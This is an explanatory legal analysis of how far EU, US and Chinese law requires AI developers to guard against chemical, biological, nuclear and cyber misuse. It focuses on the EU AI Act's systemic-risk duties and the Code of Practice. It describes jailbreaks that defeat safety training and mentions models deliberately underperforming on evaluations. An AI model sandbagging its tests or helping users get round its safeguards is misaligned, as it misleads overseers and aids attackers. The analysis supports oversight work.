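# Legal force of AI weapons-misuse safeguards in the EU, the United States and China

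## What weapons-misuse safeguards are and what makes them legally required

A weapons-misuse safeguard is a measure that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes to keep the model from helping people build or use mass-casualty weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN) or mount major cyberattacks. Most of these models are general-purpose. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains one large model, and people use it for anything from tax questions to laboratory work. A model that can tutor a student in virology could also give a would-be attacker knowledge they lack.

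Governments in the European Union, the United States and China have all said that AI models should not give this kind of help, but these statements do not by themselves oblige companies to do anything. As of December 2026, the instruments behind them range from a statute with fines to guidance that companies are free to ignore. Developers first adopted several of the main safeguards under their own policies.

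### How a model could help an attacker

For biological and chemical weapons, the worry is mainly that AI models could provide expertise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the evidence, general-purpose models can explain relevant procedures, tailor advice to a person's circumstances and help work out why an experiment failed. Much of the underlying information is already on the internet, but a model saves the labour of finding and combining it. It can also supply some of the practical know-how that people normally learn only in the laboratory. In one study the review cites, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

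It is much less certain how far this raises the real danger. An attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures. Researchers try to measure a model's effect through "uplift studies", which compare how people perform with a model and with the internet alone. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but their samples were small. A more recent one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The models tested go out of date quickly, and in many places researchers cannot lawfully test actual weapons work, so they substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Experts disagree about whether novices or people with training would benefit most, and a safeguard that stops novices may do little against trained people.

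The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, because attackers already use these tools. The same review describes a November 2025 case in which a developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in only for critical decisions. Capabilities have advanced since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to document its tests and safeguards, describes a supervised experiment on a widely used browser. Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

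Defenders also look for flaws in software, so a model that refused every question about vulnerabilities would be of little use to the people who patch them. Biology has the same difficulty because research on vaccines overlaps with research on pathogens. Most safeguards are therefore attempts to block some requests and allow others within a legitimate field of work.

### What developers do about it

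A developer usually starts with capability tests, which measure what the model could contribute to weapons development if it did not refuse. Testers often use a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

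The results were mixed, which made the judgement hard. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. But when biology specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model, their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time but fell short of a knowledgeable colleague. Reviewers found that it guessed at figures and made errors of scale. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and acknowledged some uncertainty. The company wrote the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests and made the final decision.

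The next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. On OpenAI's own test of severe biology prompts, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused harmless biology prompts slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Filters run outside the model. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the filters so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

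Account checks screen the user instead of the text. Developers ban accounts that misuse a model, and they relax some limits for people whose identity and work they have verified. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for the public and has tight limits on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser ones. The legal result for the same software can therefore depend on whether a rule applies to "the model" or "the service".

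The final safeguard is weight security, which protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and could run it without filters or account checks and train away its refusals. OpenAI encrypts stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them, and Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its biological safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and the resulting models are called "open-weight". The developer's own filters and account checks don't apply to downloaded copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many of the remaining protections. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few measures that may still work after publication, though developers struggle to do it accurately at scale.

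None of these measures is reliable alone. People bypass them with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to defeat the safety training, and OpenAI considers it likely that some broadly reusable jailbreaks will exist for any model of the current kind. Every developer would therefore breach a rule that required them to prevent all weapons help. A workable rule has to require steps (testing, reducing the risk, keeping records and reporting failures) and leave someone to judge whether those steps were good enough.

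### A ban on the user is not a duty on the developer

Most countries already punish people who make these weapons. The treaties behind those punishments place duties on states. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of such weapons on its territory (reproduced in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). Each state decides how to do so in its own law.

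In 2004, fear of terrorism prompted the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes it as binding all member states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. States must also adopt and enforce suitable laws, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Biological Security and Health*. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) found a clear increase over 18 years in national criminal laws on biological weapons. The increase coincided with the resolution, but the timing alone does not show that the resolution caused it.

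Criminal weapons laws target the person who makes, acquires or uses the weapon. They can also reach helpers, but in most legal systems a helper must know of the crime or intend it, and a company whose model answers a stranger's question usually knows nothing about the stranger's plans. Computer-crime laws similarly punish the intruder. Pharmacists, by comparison, are subject not only to the general law against poisoning but also to a rule that they keep certain drugs in a locked cabinet, which an inspector can enforce before anyone is harmed. A weapons-misuse safeguard is legally required only where a similar rule requires AI companies to take precautions.

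The word "prevent" in Article IV may already oblige states to impose such a rule on AI developers, if models turn out to matter enough. Even then, the obligation would rest on the state, and a developer would have no duty under it until the state acted.

### Hard law, soft law and the documents in between

Lawyers call a rule hard law if it binds and soft law if it guides without binding. The division is not clean, because rules vary independently in how obligatory they are, how precise they are, and how far an outside body such as a court can interpret and enforce them. A binding statute too vague for anyone to tell what would breach it may have less effect than a precise guideline that every inspector carries. Five kinds of document recur in AI policy, and each has a familiar counterpart in other fields.

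*Binding law* is a rule that those it applies to must obey or face a legal consequence. For example, Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable.

*Guidance* is an authority's advice on how to act. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the British Act, tells employers that following its guidance "is not compulsory" unless the guidance specifically states otherwise, but that those who follow it will normally be doing enough to comply. The law firm Howes Percival observes in *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice* that British enforcers still often refer to guidance from trade associations, even against firms that are not members.

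A *code of practice* sets out methods for meeting a duty that exists elsewhere in law. Its legal force depends on the consequences the law attaches to not following it. Under *Use of approved codes of practice in criminal proceedings* (2005), which is section 17 of the British Act, failure to follow an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable. But if a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow the relevant part of the code, the employer must show in court that it complied with the law in some other way.

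A *technical standard* is a detailed specification that a standards body writes, often with industry. For example, the European toy standard EN 71 covers whether small parts come loose. The standard is voluntary, but EU law presumes that a toy which meets the relevant harmonised standards satisfies the legal safety requirements they cover. Most manufacturers would rather rely on that presumption than prove compliance without it.

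A *policy framework* sets goals and suggests measures without binding the people who would carry them out. For example, Sweden's Vision Zero, which parliament adopted in 1997, aims for a road system in which nobody is killed or seriously injured. A court can fine a driver for breaking the speed limits that followed from Vision Zero, but not for breaching Vision Zero itself.

A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. "Framework" can mean a Chinese policy document, a voluntary American method for managing risk, or a company's description of its own safety tests and thresholds. Company frameworks began as voluntary documents, but a statute can require a company to have one.

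### Five questions to put to any rule

Since the title of a document settles so little, it helps to take a rule apart with five questions.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** It may be the developer that trains the model, the business that offers it to the public, the user, the state, or nobody.
2. **What must they do?** A duty to publish a policy is much lighter than a duty to test for biological risk, and either is lighter than a duty to keep the risk below a given level.
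3. **Does the text name weapons?** Some texts list CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Others speak only of safety, public security or serious harm, and leave the reader to infer the rest.
4. **Who can check?** A regulator may have power to demand documents or test the model itself. Otherwise the public has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.
5. **What follows from a breach?** Possibilities include a fine, an order to withdraw the model, the loss of a legal presumption, bad publicity, or nothing.

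A rule can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a legislature requires every provider of a large model to "manage serious risks to the public", and lets a regulator inspect the provider and fine it a tenth of its turnover. These enforcement powers are strong, but the text never mentions weapons. A company might test its model for fraud and discrimination, do nothing about pathogens, and claim that it has complied. The regulator would first have to argue that a mass-casualty attack is plainly a serious risk. It would probably win, but the text still wouldn't settle whether the company had to filter the model's outputs, have experts test it or better protect its weights.

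A ministry might publish a framework that names nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and recommends removing the relevant data from training, but nobody would be obliged to follow it. A statute could instead require each developer to publish a safety policy and keep to it. The developer would then have a legal duty and could be penalized for a breach, but it would have chosen much of the policy's content itself. If the statute did not specify which risks the policy must cover, a developer that left out biological weapons would have no duty under it to address them.

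### The three systems

The European Union's AI Act is a binding statute that requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from such models. Companies can show that they meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over advanced AI, but judges the office significantly short of resources. This shortage bears directly on the fourth question, because the office can use its powers to check models only as far as its staffing allows.

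The United States has no federal statute that requires AI developers in general to build weapons-misuse safeguards. The federal standards agency, NIST, publishes voluntary guidance on misuse, and one of its centres tests advanced models. Binding rules on developers come from the states. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail how such laws affect actual risk. Whether a safeguard is legally required therefore often depends on what companies have promised in their own documents and whether those promises can be enforced.

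China regulates generative AI mainly through rules on services offered to the public, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees. Its most direct treatment of weapons is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0, from September 2025, names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as missiles, and recommends keeping sensitive data on them out of training. They compare the framework to NIST's voluntary guidance, but expect China to turn such a document into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. One channel is the filing process, in which providers submit their service and a safety assessment to the CAC and can find nominally voluntary standards hard to avoid. According to Sheehan and Singer, control over politically sensitive content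 had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules up to that point.

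## The duty in the EU AI Act to reduce systemic risk

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) binds companies directly in every member state, without the need for national legislation. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Most of what it requires of ordinary providers is paperwork. Under Article 53, as published in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, they must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. None of this would stop a model from helping with a weapon, so any requirement for weapons-misuse safeguards must come from the further duties the Act places on providers of models with "systemic risk".

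### How a model comes under the duty

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, they apply wherever the provider is based, so a Californian or Chinese developer that offers its model in the Union has the same duties as a French one.

The model must also be general-purpose, meaning it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the Commission's rough marker for this, which is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The models behind the big chatbots easily qualify. A specialised program that designs proteins may not, and then the duties don't apply to it, even if it could be very useful to someone making a weapon.

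Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the products and services that other businesses build on the model.

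Article 51 attaches the duties to a class of models, so they apply without proof that a particular model poses a systemic risk. A model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to a Commission FAQ, the criteria include how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use.

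To avoid disputes over benchmarks, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is slightly more than 10^25.

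Compute is a convenient test because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tried the model, but it is a poor measure of what the model could contribute to a weapon. The threshold is the same whether or not a developer removes all the dangerous biology from the training data.

The threshold is also becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) traced it to the technology of 2023 and reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review among the year's priorities, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Raising the threshold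 would let the Commission concentrate on fewer models, but it would weaken protection against weapons misuse, because a model that could guide someone through a laboratory procedure in 2025 can still do so after larger models are released.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. The Act's reasoning, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, is that developers plan training runs and allocate computing power in advance. Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model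 that it discovers without being notified. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

### The four duties

Once a model is in the class, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires four things of its provider.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results. Capability tests and attempted jailbreaks both fit this description. Article 55 sets no pass mark and does not specify whether the testers must come from outside the company.

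The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", along with their sources, whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. Use matters most for weapons, because the danger comes from what a customer does with the model. Article 55 doesn't mention refusal training, output filters or account checks, so the law can require them only through this duty.

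The provider must also track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 3*, depends on results such as a death, serious harm to health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a user extracts instructions for culturing a pathogen and does nothing with them, there has probably been no serious incident, even though the safeguard may have failed as completely as in a case that ends in an attack.

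The provider must also give the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, "adequate" protection against cyberattacks and theft. This covers the theft of weights, so the Act's text supports a duty to secure weights more directly than a duty to use any filter.

Recital 114, in the copy that Mishcon de Reya publishes, states that all four duties apply to the model whether the provider offers it on its own or inside a system or product. A developer that sells the same weights in a restricted form and a less restricted one, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, therefore has to deal with the risk from both.

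### Where weapons appear

The Act mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks in Recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles, but not in Articles 3(65), 51, 52 or 55. The recital lists CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities, including help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It describes these as matters that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention, along with loss of control, self-replication, bias and disinformation.

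A recital explains why the legislature adopted a law. It doesn't bind anyone on its own, but courts and authorities read the articles in its light, as the explanatory website *euaiact.com* notes in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A recital can therefore settle what an unclear word in an article covers, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack or override an article whose meaning is plain. The Commission could penalise a company for breaching Article 55 but not for breaching recital 110, though it could cite the recital to explain why a biological attack is the kind of risk that the article is about.

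### Does Article 55 require weapons safeguards?

The case that it does can be put in four premises.

1. A provider in the class must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including those that come from the use of its model.
2. A foreseeable large-scale threat to public health, safety or security is a systemic risk if it arises from advanced capabilities and can spread at scale.
3. An advanced model's help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks is a threat of that kind.
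4. A provider cannot mitigate this threat without taking some measure that makes the help less likely or less useful, and any such measure is a weapons-misuse safeguard.

It follows that the provider must have weapons-misuse safeguards.

The premises about the duty and the definition come almost directly from the Act's articles. The claim that help with weapons meets the definition of systemic risk is easier to dispute. A provider might argue that its model only repeats what is on the internet, so the risk is not "specific" to advanced capabilities. The early uplift studies, which found small or no effects, would give this argument some support. The provider might add that a single nerve-agent attack does not spread "across the value chain", or that an attack on another continent is not a risk at Union level.

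These arguments are weaker than they look. Article 55 covers "possible" risks and the definition covers reasonably foreseeable effects, so the Commission need not wait for proof that a model has raised the danger. A company whose own tests show significant help with known weapons, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.1, would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The capability also spreads through every product built on the model, even if each attack is local. Where the definition remains unclear, recital 110 supports including weapons. The Commission reads the Act the same way. Published when enforcement began, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the additional duties as addressing large-scale harm and included CBRN incidents and cyber offence among its examples. That statement does not bind the EU's courts, but a provider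 that ignored the risk of weapons misuse would be taking a considerable legal risk.

A more serious objection is that Article 55 requires companies to "mitigate", or reduce, systemic risks but does not say by how much. A company that trained its model to refuse the ten most obvious questions about anthrax would have reduced the risk a little. Neighbouring duties require evaluation tools to reflect the "state of the art" and cybersecurity to be "adequate", but the duty to mitigate has no such qualifier. Even the "reasonably practicable" test in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act gives a court more guidance.

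Other legal provisions and principles can fill part of the gap. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, so at least those providers' measures must be adequate. The EU principle of proportionality also supports requiring adequate measures. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the strictness of the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of the harm. Its framework concerns controls across the Act's risk tiers, but the same reasoning would require far stricter controls against a pandemic pathogen than against a risk of minor fraud, and ten refusals about anthrax would not be enough.

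The argument holds up to a point. A provider covered by Article 55 that took no measures against weapons misuse, or only token ones, would very likely be in breach. But the article does not specify whether a provider must filter its outputs or may rely on refusal training alone. That detail has to come from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, or from the Commission's judgement in a particular case.

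### Models and activities outside the duty

Most models fall below the compute threshold. Their providers have only the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53, unless other evidence shows that a model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. A small model that proved unusually good at virology could come under Article 55 by designation, but only after someone had identified that capability.

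A provider that publishes a model's weights still has the duty to reduce systemic risk. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exception. The broader exemption in Article 2(12) applies only to AI "systems", meaning finished applications, not to models. Because the provider can't enforce filters on downloaded copies, it has to reduce the risk before release or decide against releasing the weights. Recital 110 lists the release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Someone who downloads the model and trains away its refusals will usually have no duty under Article 55, because, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

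Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems that companies supply, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Like the open-source exemption, this exclusion refers to systems, not models, so a company that sells a model to the public and also builds a tool on it for an army keeps its duties for the model. The wording is less clear about a model that a company makes solely for a defence ministry, although the same paragraph also preserves member states' powers over national security.

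Two research exclusions in the Act cover models as well as systems. Article 2(6) covers those that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's model for studying protein folding could qualify, but a commercial model does not qualify merely because many of its customers are scientists. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act therefore excludes such models twice.

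The exclusion for work before release is a problem for weapons safeguards, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and thieves could steal its weights too. Other parts of the Act seem to assume some control at this stage: Article 55 covers risks from "development", and the duty to notify can begin during training. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses only internally from the duties, but not those with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) shows. However, recitals have limited legal force, and lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion for testing reaches.

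If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). OpenAI's o3, which outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, was already in use in spring 2025, so the duty to reduce its risks does not yet apply, even if it counts as a model with systemic risk. The grace period does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which was released in 2026.

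### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus delayed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but not the duties on models with systemic risk. In the Act, "high-risk" describes AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement or medical devices, and a model's ability to help with weapons does not put it in that category. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

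In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus amended only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. WSGR Data Advisor likewise concluded that the delay did not affect when enforcement starts for these models, as Christoph had expected from the draft in May.

The Omnibus also added a ban that is an example of an explicit duty to build safeguards. From 2 December 2026, companies may not put on the market AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent it. Examples in the accompanying recital include data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Developers use much the same techniques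 against weapons misuse. The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to a small image generator as well as to a product built on the largest models.

The law explicitly requires safeguards for intimate images but not for weapons, which is weak evidence that Article 55 does not require weapons safeguards. A ban on a product needs a precise boundary, whereas the legislature wrote the duty on systemic risk two years earlier in general terms, to cover dangers that it could not list in full. The contrast is better evidence that the law gives providers less guidance on weapons, since it requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output for intimate images but only tells providers to "mitigate" the risk for weapons.

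## The EU Code of Practice as a voluntary way to meet a binding duty

The Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a process open to many stakeholders, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter, the only one that deals with weapons, is for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

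### What Articles 55(2) and 56 do with the Code

Until a harmonised standard is available, Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to prove that it meets the duties on systemic risk, instead of having to show the Commission its own adequate means of compliance. A company's statutory duties are the same whether or not it signs the Code.

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, although it is often said to. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act grants that presumption only to providers that comply with harmonised standards. It states only that providers "may rely on" codes. Recital 117 similarly calls codes a "central tool" on which providers should be able to rely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states among its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence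 of compliance".

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on standards, a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. Following the Code does not shift that burden. If the AI Office doubts that a signatory's biological safeguards are adequate, the company can point to the Code, but the Office can reply that the Code was not enough in this case. Article 55(2) refers to providers that "adhere" to a code, so a company that signed the Code but skipped its evaluations could not rely on it.

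The Code still carries considerable weight in practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. If the Commission later argued that a company had followed the whole Code and still done too little, it would have to justify departing from its own assessment. The arrangement resembles the approved codes under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not in itself a breach of the AI Act, but the company then has to show in some other way that it met the duty behind the deadline. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis that compares the Code with codes of conduct under EU data protection law, calls it an "industry-driven yet enforceable framework". That is slightly too strong, because the Commission can enforce Article 55 but not the Code itself.

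Article 56 of the EU AI Act governs how codes of practice are drawn up. In the Act's 2024 version, the article's sixth paragraph let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding decision, and give it "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus replaced that paragraph in July 2026. Under the new text, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy, but it can no longer give a code general validity. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code. The natural reading is that a code the Commission has found adequate qualifies.

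Under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus did not change, the Commission may set common rules for these duties itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Those rules would bind everyone subject to the duties. Companies that prefer a voluntary code therefore have some reason to keep it credible.

### What a signatory undertakes on weapons and cyberattacks

The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves room to argue that a model's help with a weapon does not count, but a signatory to the Code gives up that argument. Samwald and colleagues list four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess, whatever other risks it identifies: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at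 any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The cyber offence entry applies the same two tests to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so help with breaking into one person's email would fall outside it.

The safety and security framework is the company's standing plan for these risks. It describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence over the decision to proceed with a model. The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. It reassesses the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

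The company then develops scenarios for each risk. For example, someone with basic laboratory training might use the model to find out why a virus culture keeps failing. The company estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of a number.

The chapter's testing requirements are much more demanding than those in Article 55. Testers have to draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, which may mean giving the model tools or training it further. They also have to guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. They need suitable access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations. Finally, they have to test how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

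Qualified independent evaluators have to test the model too, unless the company searched early and found nobody suitable, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. (The AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.)

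Under the exception for similar models, a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can serve as the reference even if it never went through the chapter's assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3 is old enough to qualify. Its results on virology troubleshooting might be reasonable grounds for ruling it out, but OpenAI would be the first to judge that.

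After the tests, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN and cyber offence, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have roughly this form. The company adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If it finds the risk acceptable, it may proceed; otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. This applies to development and internal use as well as release, so on paper the chapter covers unreleased models, although it is uncertain whether the Act itself does.

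The safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attack given how the company distributes the model. The chapter lists filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users, but only as examples. A signatory could in principle rely on refusal training alone, but it would have to show that this was sufficient. That would be difficult for a model with serious biological capabilities, given how often jailbreaks succeed, and harder still for a developer that publishes its weights.

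The chapter is more precise about securing model weights. The company sets a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and a non-state group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. The goal has to cover other attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, only if the company expects them. The chapter then lists measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every copy, and a company that departs from one of them has to achieve the same objective another way. A model is exempt from all of this if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but as open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models.

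By the time it puts the model on the market, the company has to give the AI Office a model report. The report contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and a detailed justification for considering the risk acceptable. The company also has to identify the conditions under which that justification would fail. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. It has to publish only a summary of the report, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

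For serious incidents, the chapter turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines for an initial report, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

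A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

These deadlines do not cover a user who extracts instructions for culturing a pathogen but never acts on them. The chapter calls a case that could have become a serious incident a "near miss". A near miss can oblige the company to update its model report, and the AI Office would then receive the update. The Office could therefore learn of a failed safeguard before anyone was hurt, but more slowly, and only if the company thought the failure undermined its case for release.

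### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The chapter leaves the provider to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. The provider defines the tiers, chooses the safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One sets its critical tier at significant help to a person with basic technical training, and the other sets it at guiding a complete novice through the whole process without any other assistance. The first would have to add safeguards well before the second, but both could describe what they did in the chapter's terms.

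Critics see this as a basic weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office's enforcement depends on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. She points out that providers choose what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

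The complaint about disclosure is overstated for signatories, because the chapter requires them to justify their tiers, explain in the model report how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of their key decisions for the AI Office. Martino Lena makes a stronger case about comparison and about disclosure to the public, who may see only a summary.

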